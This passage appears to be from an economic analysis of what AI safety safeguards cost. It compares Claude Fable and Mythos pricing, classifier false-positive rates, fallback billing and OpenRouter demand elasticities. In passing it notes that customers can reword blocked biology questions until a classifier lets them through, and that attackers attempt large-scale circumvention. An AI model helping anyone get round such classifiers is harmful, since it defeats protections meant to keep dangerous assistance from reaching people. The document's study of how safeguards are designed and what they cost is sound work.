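Subsidies can widen or narrow the price gap between closed and open-weight models. Investors' money narrows it by keeping closed models cheap. The gap widens when the maker of an open-weight model gives its parameters away, because hosts don't have to pay for the training. A host that sells below cost to win customers widens it further. A change in any of these subsidies could easily move the gap by more than the cost of a 1% overhead.

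## Comparing one model sold with and without safeguards

Price differences between companies' models reflect brand, markup and capability as well as safeguards. Anthropic offers the closest thing on the market to a controlled comparison because it sells one model under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only customers Anthropic has approved can use it.

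### One price through three versions

Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it launched them together in June 2026. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, lists the same price for both September models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both November models.

| Version | Release | Input and output price per million tokens, both models | Who could use Mythos |
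|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | June 9 | $10 and $50 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies |
| 5.1 | September 1 | $10 and $50 | Vetted individuals and organizations, starting with life scientists |
| 5.2 | November 9 | $8 and $40 | Organizations approved for cybersecurity or biomedical work |

Anthropic's list prices therefore include no surcharge for safeguards and no discount for accepting them. The price gap stayed at zero even though Anthropic made Fable's safeguards less intrusive between June and November. If Anthropic priced the safeguards separately, the gap would probably have changed. But Anthropic may set one price for each model and apply it to both products, so three equal prices can't be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

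### What an equal price can hide

The safeguards could still cost Anthropic money, since it could easily absorb a 1% overhead without changing a round-number price. Mythos also may not be any cheaper to serve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" rather than none, so Anthropic may screen just as much text on both models. Anthropic also has to vet Mythos customers, which could cancel out any saving on computing.

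A bigger problem is that Anthropic rations Mythos, so its price doesn't have to balance supply and demand. Suppose 1,000 security companies each want a billion output tokens a month. Each would pay up to $70 per million for Mythos but only $50 for Fable, which blocks part of their work. Anthropic approves 100 of them for Mythos and charges $50 for either model. The price lists show no safety tax, yet each of the other 900 companies would pay an extra $20,000 a month to avoid the safeguards. If anyone could buy Mythos, Anthropic could charge more for it, and some of the $20-per-million difference would appear in its price.

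Mythos 5 cost 60% less than Mythos Preview even though both were restricted, so scarcity alone doesn't seem to determine the price of Mythos. Equal prices with and without safeguards are therefore good evidence about how Anthropic sets its price list, but weak evidence about how much the safeguards burden its customers.

### The difference in finished work

The safeguards' effect on test scores is not reflected in the price list. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A footnote to the launch announcement, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance, and paddo points out that none is about cybersecurity.

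If every attempt costs the same, Fable's cost per completed task is 60.9/55.8 times that of Mythos, or 9% higher. A 1% computing overhead would raise the effective price much less. The 9% figure applies only to this unusually hard set of tasks and to safeguards that Anthropic had already improved on.

Each score also has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap would be about two standard errors wide if the errors were independent. The footnote is stronger evidence that the safeguards caused the gap, because Anthropic could see which tasks they had interrupted.

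The gap doesn't reveal how many attempts the safeguards blocked. If a blocked attempt scored zero, which is how Anthropic treated them on two other tests, then blocking about 8% of attempts would be enough. If Opus 4.8 took over and solved 40% of the blocked tasks, the safeguards would have had to block about 24%. (Both estimates assume that the blocked tasks were of average difficulty.)

The difference was much smaller in one test of the 5.2 models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, which amounts to a difference of less than 1% in cost per completed task. The previous models' scores on that test had standard errors of about 4 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The two comparisons used different tests, so they don't measure how much the safeguards improved between versions.

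The loss is much larger for offensive cybersecurity work. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that Anthropic considered Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on those tasks. A customer in that field gains almost nothing from the newer model. Anthropic intends the safeguards to have this effect, so the loss isn't due to false positives.

### How often the safeguards intervene

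At the June launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This puts an upper limit of 5% on the share of sessions with a false positive. The figure is not itself a false positive rate, because it includes dangerous requests. It also includes ordinary biology and chemistry questions, most of which Anthropic had chosen to send to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

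Safeguards can affect a much larger share of sessions than of requests. In one test of Fable 5.1, where AI agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions, Anthropic found that the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but under 1% of all turns. This can happen when runs are long. If each turn has an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, a run of about 250 turns has a 72% chance of at least one block. The safeguards also check files, search results and other text the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, so an agent can trigger them with material its user never typed.

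False positives fell unevenly in an early outside test. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
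| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and the safeguards blocked 72% of those. A customer who asked such questions in 2% of requests would have had about 1.4% of all requests blocked. The test is also too small to measure low rates. The safeguards blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 8%.

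Anthropic has since reduced false positives, cutting biology-related fallbacks by 85% in August. If the same cut applied to the outside test, the number of blocked questions would fall from 43 to about 6. Axios also reported an 85% reduction when Fable 5.1 came out in September, but this was probably the same improvement. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so multiplying the two reductions would be a mistake.

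In September, Anthropic announced a 60% reduction in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from allowing more kinds of requests. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying that customers could now use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. Allowing a kind of request removes its blocks without making the classifier more accurate. This makes the model more useful to customers but gives up some protection, whereas better accuracy would make it more useful without that loss. Even after the change, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

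An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few customers. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that in June, Anthropic estimated that its restrictions on helping to develop advanced AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent as many requests as the average customer, the restrictions would affect about 30% of their traffic. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's answers to such requests without telling the user, but dropped that plan within 48 hours and made the fallback visible. An outsider couldn't have measured the hidden version by counting blocked requests.

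### Who pays for a blocked request

A fallback can involve two charges, one for the attempt on Fable and one for the answer from Opus. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at the June launch, Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. In those cases, the customer paid only for the Opus answer.

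In September, Anthropic resumed charging for some of these blocks. As of late November, according to its *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic charges for blocks related to biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. It does not charge for blocks related to cybersecurity or general harms if they come before any output. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the reason for the block.

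The table applies these rules to a request with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens on Fable 5.1. If the request isn't blocked, it costs $1.10, with $1.00 for input and $0.10 for output. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both charge $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the same request would cost $0.55 on either model.

| What happens | Charge for Fable | Charge for Opus | Total |
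|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $1.10 | None | $1.10 |
| Cybersecurity block before output, Opus 4.8 answers | None | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Biology block before output, Opus answers | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |
| Block after 1,000 output tokens, Opus starts again | $1.05 | $0.55 | $1.60 |
| Reasoning-extraction block before output, no fallback | $1.00 | None | $1.00 |

Biology requests go to Opus 5 by default, but a customer can choose Opus 4.8 and pay the same $1.55. The September change therefore nearly tripled the price of a blocked biology request, from $0.55 to $1.55, while Fable's list price stayed the same.

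API customers have to turn on fallback themselves. Without it, neither request in the example gets an answer, but the customer still pays $1.00 for the biology request and nothing for the cybersecurity request.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. The charge is a weak deterrent for short prompts, since an attacker who sends 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would pay only $100 if Fable blocked them all. It is a stronger deterrent for long prompts, but those are also the prompts where a false positive costs an honest customer the most.

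Caching changes the calculation because each model has its own cache. When a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, Opus has to process all the earlier text again, and Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the ordinary input rate to store it for five minutes. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that reduces the charge for the Opus request to what it would have been if the conversation had been on Opus from the start, but doesn't cover the charge for the blocked attempt on Fable.

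Suppose all 100,000 input tokens are already in Fable 5.1's cache. An unblocked request costs 2.5 cents to read the cache and 10 cents for output, or 12.5 cents in total. If Fable blocks the request and charges for it, the total without the credit is 70 cents, mostly for storing the text in Opus's cache. The credit lowers this to 12.5 cents, the same as if Fable had answered. It expires after five minutes and isn't available for batch jobs, so some customers who write their own retry code could still pay the higher price.

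### The average effect on the effective price

Let *b* be the share of requests that Fable blocks before any output. If Anthropic charges for every block and Opus answers each blocked request, the average bill for the uncached example is

$1.10 × (1 − *b*) + $1.55 × *b* = $1.10 + $0.45 × *b*

If Anthropic doesn't charge for the blocks, the average is $1.10 − $0.55 × *b*. More false positives then lower the bill, because a cheaper model answers more requests.

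The bill alone is therefore a misleading measure of the effective price. Let *v* be the value of an Opus answer as a fraction of that of a Fable answer. The effective price per Fable-equivalent answer is the average bill divided by (1 − *b*) + *v* × *b*. The last column of the table assumes *v* = 0.5.

| Share of requests blocked | Change in bill if blocks are free | Change in bill if Anthropic charges for blocks | Change in effective price with charges, if *v* = 0.5 |
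|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.05% | +0.04% | +0.1% |
| 1% | −0.5% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| 5% | −2.5% | +2.0% | +4.7% |
| 20% | −10% | +8% | +20% |
| 50% | −25% | +20% | +61% |

An Opus answer costs half as much as Fable's, so when blocks are free, the effective price is unchanged if the answer is also worth half as much. If it is worth less than half, the customer loses. If Anthropic charges for the block, the customer loses even when the Opus answer is just as good.

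For a typical customer with a block rate of 1% or less, the effect is no larger than that of a 1% computing overhead, but a biology company with half its requests blocked could face an effective price increase of more than 60%. Across all customers, the changes in bills could nearly cancel out. If Fable blocked 5% of requests and half of those blocks were free, the average bill would fall by 0.2%, even though the blocked requests went to a weaker model.

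These averages treat each request separately, but one block can affect the rest of a conversation. On the API, after one fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour. In its apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Ten uncached requests like the one in the example would cost $11.00 on Fable. If Fable blocks the first for biology and Opus answers all ten, the customer pays $6.50, which is $4.50 less, but gets no answers from Fable. Because one block can move several requests, the share of requests that a classifier blocks can understate the share that it moves to another model.

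A charged block raises the cost of a request by a larger percentage on Fable 5.2 because the model is cheaper. An unblocked request costs $0.88 and a blocked one $1.35, an increase of 53%, compared with 41% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's billing page names Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2, so this calculation assumes that the same rules apply to 5.2.

Other changes can hide these effects in a customer's bill. ITPro reports that Anthropic estimates cheaper cached tokens made Fable 5.1 about 25% less expensive than Fable 5 for typical work, and up to 45% less expensive for work with many automated steps. To measure the cost of blocks, a customer would need to separate charges by model and compare the same tasks before and after a change in safeguards.

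### Removing dangerous knowledge during training

In October 2026, Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training instead of relying on a classifier to block requests about it. The model does the same amount of computing per token whatever text it learned from, so this safeguard adds nothing to the cost of a request, and *s* is zero in the price identity. Selecting the training material is a fixed cost that comes out of the markup.

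If filtering cost $1 million and the model then processed 100 trillion tokens, filtering would cost 1 cent per million tokens. Screening the same traffic at 7 cents per million would cost $7 million. Filtering would cost more than screening only if the model processed fewer than about 14 trillion tokens. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model pays nothing for filtering the maker has already done.

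A model trained without cyberattack material should be worse at hacking, and it may also be worse at related defensive work, such as recognizing an attack or testing a company's own systems. These failures don't appear as blocked requests, so the safeguard could make the model less useful to customers even if its false positive rate were zero. Anthropic can relax Fable's safeguards for an approved security team without training a new model, but a company that has filtered its training data would have to train the model further to restore the missing skill.

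The effect on price is harder to isolate than it is for Fable and Mythos. A fair comparison would need an otherwise identical Kimi trained on the unfiltered material. Comparing K3.1 Pro with an earlier Kimi would mix the effect of filtering with every other change in the model, and a general improvement could completely hide the loss from filtering. Filtering doesn't raise Moonshot's cost per token, but it could still lower the price if security customers are willing to pay less for the model.

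## Estimating how buyers respond to price

If a safeguard raises a model's price, the sales its seller loses depend on the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 2%. Published estimates for AI models range from nearly zero to about −2, and almost all of them use data from OpenRouter. The estimates differ partly because researchers used different methods and partly because they measured different elasticities, most of which are the wrong ones for a safety tax that falls on a single company.

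### Whose price rises

Buyers react more strongly when they can get something similar at the old price. If one host of an open-weight model charges more, buyers can get the same model from another host. If a company raises the price of a closed model, buyers who won't pay more have to switch to a different model, possibly from the same company. If every seller's price rises at once, perhaps because a law requires a safeguard, buyers can only pay more, use fewer tokens or do without.

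Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use a standard model of these choices. Buyers weigh each model's capability against its price, and those who leave one model spread across the others in proportion to the others' popularity. Under those assumptions, the elasticities are:

- for one model, −*λ* × (1 − *s*)
- for all of one company's models, −*λ* × (1 − *S*)
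- for every paid model at once, −*λ* × *s*₀

Here *λ* is how strongly price affects buyers' choices, *s* is the model's share of tokens, *S* is the company's share, and *s*₀ is the share of alternatives whose price stays the same.

In the data for early 2026, three leading companies had an average share of 27%, and free versions and minor models had the other 19%. A typical frontier model had 1.6%. If *λ* is 2, the elasticity is −1.97 for one model, −1.46 for one company and −0.38 for all paid models. A company that raised its prices by 1% would lose about 1.5% of its tokens if it acted alone, but only 0.4% if its competitors did the same. The second loss is about a quarter of the first for any value of *λ*. The true gap is probably narrower, because these formulas leave out buyers who respond to a higher price by using fewer tokens for the same task.

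The company-wide elasticity is the relevant one when only one company bears the safety tax. If that company puts safeguards only on its best model, as Anthropic does with its strongest safeguards, the sales lost on that model overstate the company's loss, because some customers will switch to its other models.

### Why a simple comparison finds almost no response

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study plots each model's usage against the average price its customers paid after caching discounts. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about −0.06.

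The estimate is a correlation across models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small open-weight model Qwen 2 7B, and customers used it about 9,000 times as much. Raising Qwen's price wouldn't make it more popular. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that a company could raise its price without losing customers.

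Demirer and colleagues removed most of this problem by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model, using 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and token sales. The estimated elasticity was −0.55 when they ignored differences between models and −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for each host's lasting advantages and daily changes in each model's popularity, is −1.11 (95% confidence interval about −0.68 to −1.54).

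Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which favors cheaper hosts unless customers pick one. The estimate also covers only open-weight models and measures how demand moves between hosts within days. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller in the short run, although years of falling prices could lead companies to find many new uses for AI.

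### Where the buyers go

Hosts of the same model are much closer substitutes than two different models. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tried to estimate demand for individual models over 27 weeks from August 2025, but the models' prices barely changed. Changes in a model's own price accounted for only 0.02% of the variation in prices. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. The average price of a product changes more often, although sometimes only because customers have moved to a cheaper model within that product.

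Lisk's elasticity estimate of −0.78 depends on his assumption that total AI use is twice what he observed in the data. If the total is 1.5 times observed use, the elasticity is −1.10, and at 2.5 times it is −1.21. At three times, the model breaks down and gives a positive elasticity, which would mean that customers buy more when the price rises.

His finding about which products buyers switch to is more stable. When one product's price rises by 1%, usage of another product rises by an average of 0.126% if both are open-weight or both are closed, but by only 0.008% if one is open-weight and the other closed. The ratio is about 15, with an error range of 10 to 49, and it hardly changes when the assumed market size falls from 2 to 1.5 times the observed usage.

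A closed-model company that raises its price would therefore lose customers mainly to other closed-model companies, even though open-weight models are several times cheaper. If those rivals have similar safeguards and costs, the company's disadvantage is smaller than a comparison with unguarded open-weight models would suggest. However, Lisk sorted products only into open-weight and closed, so his results can't show whether buyers also treat strongly and weakly guarded models as separate groups.

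### How quickly buyers react

Buyers need time to test a new model and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues followed 261 models in weekly data and estimated that buyers make half of their eventual adjustment in about five and a half weeks. In their model, the share of the full response that has arrived *k* weeks after a price change is

1 − 0.88^(*k* + 1)

That is 12% in the week of the change, 40% three weeks later and 78% eleven weeks later. A study of only the first week could miss most of the response.

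Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7 by comparing models of similar capability. They then followed closed models for up to 16 weeks after changes in their own list prices. With an allowance for slow adjustment, this gave an elasticity of about −0.9, with a margin of error from roughly −0.4 to −1.5. They also calculated how sensitive buyers would have to be to explain sellers' markups, which gave values of *λ* from about 1.4 to 2. This last method assumes that companies set the most profitable price, so it isn't independent evidence that they do.

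### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, prices changed much more than in most of these studies. From July 27 to August 14, customers who bought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra through OpenRouter paid half price. With OpenAI's list-price cuts of July 30, the total discount reached 90% on Luna and 60% on Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily usage during the discount with daily usage from July 8 to 26. (The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use.) Luna's usage rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and Terra's to 5.6 times. Usage of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose to 1.11 times its earlier level.

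For changes this large, dividing one percentage by the other gives a misleading answer. Luna's usage rose by 1,280% after a 90% cut, which would make the elasticity −14. Logarithms treat a tenfold fall and a tenfold rise as equal in size:

elasticity = ln(13.8) / ln(0.10) = 2.62 / −2.30 = −1.14

The table repeats the calculation for Terra and makes two adjustments. The first divides each model's growth by Sol's, in case usage of all three would have risen anyway. The second also accounts for the first three days, when the discount was only 50%.

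| Calculation | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Full discount, no adjustment | −1.14 | −1.88 |
| Adjusted for Sol's growth | −1.09 | −1.77 |
| Adjusted for Sol's growth and the first three days | −1.23 | −1.84 |

The adjustments don't fix every weakness in these figures. All three models came out on July 9, so the baseline period includes their launch, when customers were still trying them out. Sol launched the same day but is an imperfect control. Some of its customers may have moved to the discounted models, which would lower its usage, and OpenAI made Sol faster in the API on July 30, which would raise it. Terra and Luna also compete with each other, so either might have grown more if OpenAI had discounted it alone.

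Some of the demand that the discount seemed to create may have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's direct sales. The half-price offer was on purchases through OpenRouter, so a company that normally bought directly from OpenAI could save money by sending the same work through the marketplace. Customers could also have brought forward large jobs that didn't need to run that month, or tried the models because they were new and almost free.

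OpenRouter attributes about three-quarters of Luna and Terra's gain in token share to share lost by competitors. Together, the two models went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens, while competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Even so, competitors' token usage rose slightly during the discount, so OpenRouter's total usage must have grown by at least 6% for their share to fall as it did. Some of the extra Luna and Terra usage may therefore have been new work rather than work taken from competitors.

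Usage after the discount is even harder to reconcile with a simple elasticity. The price of both models doubled on August 15, yet their combined daily usage over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Taken literally, this implies an elasticity of about +0.5. OpenRouter later explained that the increase came mostly from "a few whales", its term for very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used the models during the discount, only 32% used them in those six days.

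The discounts are good evidence that a very large price cut can attract a lot of usage quickly, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a 1% price increase, which few customers would notice and no provider would advertise.

### From overhead to lost tokens

To convert a safeguard's overhead into lost sales, suppose the seller passes the cost on in full and raises its price by the same percentage as its cost. If *h* is the overhead and *e* is the elasticity without its minus sign, the fraction of tokens it still sells is

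(1 + *h*)^(−*e*)

Revenue falls by less than the number of tokens sold, because the remaining customers pay more per token. The table uses an elasticity of −1.1, which is close to several of the estimates, and one of −3 for a company whose customers can switch more easily.

| Elasticity | Overhead | Tokens lost | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| −1.1 | 23.7% | 21% | 2.1% |
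| −3 | 1% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| −3 | 23.7% | 47% | 35% |

Because this seller keeps the same percentage markup, its profit before fixed costs falls by the same percentage as its revenue. At an elasticity of −1.1, Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers would have cut the seller's token sales by a fifth but its revenue and profit by only about 2%. At −3, they would have cut its revenue and profit by a third.

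The losses are smaller if the seller adds only the dollar cost of the safeguard to its price. With a markup of 2, a 1% overhead raises the price by 0.5%, and a 23.7% overhead raises it by about 12%. The seller would lose 0.5% of its token sales with the smaller overhead and 12% with the larger one at an elasticity of −1.1, or 1.5% and 29% at −3.

A loss of 1% would be very hard to see in market data. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue falls by about 7% a week on average after its first month, usually with no change in its price, because rivals keep releasing better models. A 1.1% loss is about one day of that decline, and it would arrive gradually over several months. The loss from a 23.7% overhead would equal three to nine weeks of the decline, so an outsider would have a better chance of detecting it, but would still need a similar model with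 no price change for comparison.

### Why −1.1 can't be one company's elasticity

Under the markup rule, the most profitable price is *e* / (*e* − 1) times the serving cost, where *e* is the elasticity without its minus sign. That is 11 times cost at an elasticity of −1.1 and 1.5 times cost at −3. If the elasticity is between 0 and −1, there is no most profitable price, because every increase raises revenue and reduces the total cost of serving customers.

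| Estimate | What its price refers to | Elasticity | Most profitable markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, compared with one another | −0.06 | No limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, list-price changes | One model | −0.9 | No limit |
| Lisk, market twice the observed usage | A group of one company's models | −0.78 | No limit |
| Lisk, market 1.5 times the observed usage | A group of one company's models | −1.10 | 11 |
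| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open-weight model | −1.11 | 10 |
| Luna discount, adjusted for Sol | One model | −1.09 | 12 |
| Terra discount, adjusted for Sol | One model | −1.77 | 2.3 |

A markup of 10 or 11 is implausible for a host that competes with 20 others to sell the same model, since any of them could undercut it and still make a large profit. Such a markup would be surprising for Anthropic too. If its average price were 11 times its serving cost, it would spend 9% of its revenue on serving customers. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing in the first nine months of 2026, so five-sixths of that spending would have to be for research and other purposes.

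Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated actual markups by comparing the price charged by an open-weight model's maker with the cheapest other host's price, which should be close to the serving cost. The typical maker charged 3.7 times as much, and the middle half of the data ran from 1.25 to about 6 times. By the markup rule, these ratios correspond to an elasticity of −1.4 for the typical maker and −5 to −1.2 for the middle half. There is no such estimate for closed models.

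A company that really faced an elasticity of −1.1 could make much more money by raising its price. Suppose it charges $20 per million tokens and spends $10 to serve them. If it doubled the price to $40, it would sell 53% fewer tokens, but its profit per million would triple from $10 to $30. Total profit before fixed costs would rise by 40%.

Lisk suggests that AI companies may accept lower profits now to attract developers, who will find it costly to leave later. This would explain why a company might keep its price low even if its customers barely react in the short run. It would also mean that the company cares about the long-run elasticity, which is larger. An estimate of −1.1 could accurately describe how buyers respond within a few weeks but greatly understate how many customers a lasting price rise would lose.

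The markup rule is also very sensitive to small changes in the elasticity when it is near −1. Within the margin of error of Demirer and colleagues' estimate, the most profitable markup could be 2.9 or anything higher. The −3 in the earlier table is an assumption, but it implies a more ordinary markup of 1.5 and is within the range that Zhang and colleagues' price comparisons suggest.

### Prices respond to demand

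Most of these estimates probably understate how much buyers care about price, because sellers set prices with demand in mind. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash to about three times its launch price in July 2025, and DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, both increases came after customers had adopted the models. A researcher who compared prices with usage would see popular models becoming more expensive and could wrongly conclude that customers didn't mind.

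Price cuts can mislead in the same way if they follow weak demand. When OpenAI cut its prices in July, Axios described customers as increasingly interested in price. If Luna had been about to lose customers to cheaper rivals, its usage without the cut would have fallen below the July baseline, and the calculation would understate how much buyers responded.

Economists usually look for something that changes the price for reasons unrelated to demand. Zhang and colleagues tried using the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models in early 2025, which made some rivals look more overpriced than others. They then repeated the calculation for 26 eight-week periods and got similar results in every one, whether or not DeepSeek had released anything. So the method was measuring lasting differences between cheap and expensive models rather than buyers' reactions to DeepSeek.

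A seller could measure how buyers respond to price by randomly assigning different prices to different customers. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) argues that past sales records are usually not enough and recommends at least one randomized trial, with separate comparisons for different types of customer. It also warns against counting customers as having refused an offer if a technical fault kept them from seeing it.

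Such a trial could easily distinguish an elasticity of −1.1 from one of −3 if it were large enough, because a 10% price increase would reduce usage by 10% in the first case and 25% in the second. The trial would have to run for months to capture customers who switch slowly. It would also need many customers, because a few of OpenRouter's heaviest users in one group could outweigh everyone else.

### Who buys through OpenRouter

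OpenRouter has grown from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but it is still a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated its share at about 1% in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's token volume has since grown no faster than the total Google reports for its own products, so OpenRouter's share may not have changed much.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are software developers who chose a marketplace because it lets them change models by editing one line of code. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining buyers as the most sensitive to both price and capability. Programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter has sorted by purpose, so any average across the marketplace largely reflects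 what programmers do.

Businesses elsewhere seem to switch less. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and found that more than half used only one model in a typical month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their work to one. These companies might still respond to a price rise, but a company that has never built its software around a second model will take longer to switch.

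A company's overall elasticity is the average of its customer groups' elasticities, weighted by how much each group buys. Suppose a company makes 10% of its sales to developers with an elasticity of −3 and 90% to contract customers with an elasticity of −1.5. Its overall elasticity is −1.65, so a 1% price rise would lose it about 1.6% of its tokens, although OpenRouter's figures would show a loss of almost 3%.

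## Testing whether buyers leave because of safeguards

Safeguards can drive customers away even when the price stays the same, by blocking their work, requiring that the provider keep their data, or making them distrust the answers. An analyst can distinguish these customers from those who left for something cheaper because each cause affects different work or different customers.

| Reason for leaving | Work affected | Customers affected most |
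|---|---|---|
| Price | All | Heavy users |
| Blocked requests | Biology, chemistry, security and some coding | Specialists in those fields |
| Data retention | All | Companies whose contracts or regulators restrict who may hold their data |
| Distrust | Possibly all | Anyone who can't tell whether a safeguard has changed an answer |

### Comparing exposed and unexposed work

To isolate the effect of blocked requests, an analyst can separate exposed tasks, which a classifier sometimes blocks, from unexposed tasks, which it almost never does. For Fable, biology and security are exposed and bookkeeping is not. The analyst measures the provider's share of all tokens in each group before and after the classifier changes, then calculates

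effect = (*E*₁ / *E*₀) / (*U*₁ / *U*₀) − 1

Here *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the provider's shares of exposed work before and after the change, and *U*₀ and *U*₁ are its shares of unexposed work. This is a difference-in-differences design.

Suppose a provider has 20% of both the biology market and the market for unexposed work. It tightens its biology classifier in the same month that it raises its price and a rival releases a better model. Its share falls to 18% of unexposed work and 15% of biology. The higher price and the rival's model presumably account for the fall to 18%, and would have had the same effect in biology. The formula gives −17%, so the provider lost a sixth of the biology work it would otherwise have kept because of the classifier. If biology was 5% of its sales, the classifier reduced its total sales by less than 1%, compared with about 10% for the price rise and the rival's model.

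This calculation assumes that, without the classifier change, both shares would have changed by the same percentage, which can easily be false. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Claude Code in a test of finding software vulnerabilities, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). If security teams switched to GLM because it was better at their work, the formula would wrongly count their departure as an effect of Anthropic's safeguards. Customers who do exposed work may also be more or less sensitive to price than other customers. Checking whether the two shares moved together in earlier months would reveal some of these problems, but not a rival's sudden improvement in one field.

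The analyst has to sort requests by subject rather than by whether the classifier flagged them, because a stricter classifier would enlarge the flagged group. Customers can also blur the categories by rewording a biology question until it gets through. When a fallback sends a request from Fable to Opus, Fable loses the work but Anthropic doesn't, so the analyst has to calculate the effects on the model and the company separately.

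The most serious problem is that a customer who leaves over blocked biology requests may take its other work elsewhere too. Suppose biology is 5% of a provider's sales, and the customers responsible for a sixth of that biology work stop buying from the provider. If biology is a tenth of what those customers buy, the provider loses 8.3% of its sales. Its share of unexposed work falls by 7.9%. Because the formula treats that fall as unrelated to the safeguards, it gives a loss of 9.5% of biology work, or about 0.5% of sales.

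Comparing customers instead of tasks avoids this error. The analyst would group customers by how much exposed work they did before the change, then follow their total spending. If a biotech company moved all its work elsewhere, the analyst would count all the lost spending.

### Finding a usable date

Anthropic changed its safeguards several times in 2026, but usually changed something else at the same time. It added the stricter cybersecurity classifier on July 1, the day Fable 5 returned from its suspension. Opus 5, released on July 24, dropped the biology fallback, blocked fewer security requests than Fable and did not require data retention, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It also cost half as much per token.

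August 7 is the best date for the design because the retrained biology classifier sharply reduced fallbacks while Fable's price and the model itself stayed the same. If blocked requests had been holding back biology customers, Fable's share of biology work should then have grown faster than its share of other work. But Fable 5.1 replaced the model on September 1, when only about 40% of the response would have occurred at the speed of adjustment Zhang and colleagues estimated. The analyst would also have to exclude security work from the unexposed group, since the September release loosened security safeguards.

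Published data don't appear to allow even this test, which needs one provider's weekly share of biology work. OpenRouter publishes token use by model and sorts part of its traffic by purpose. Ramp, a payments company, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. Neither seems to publish the share the test needs.

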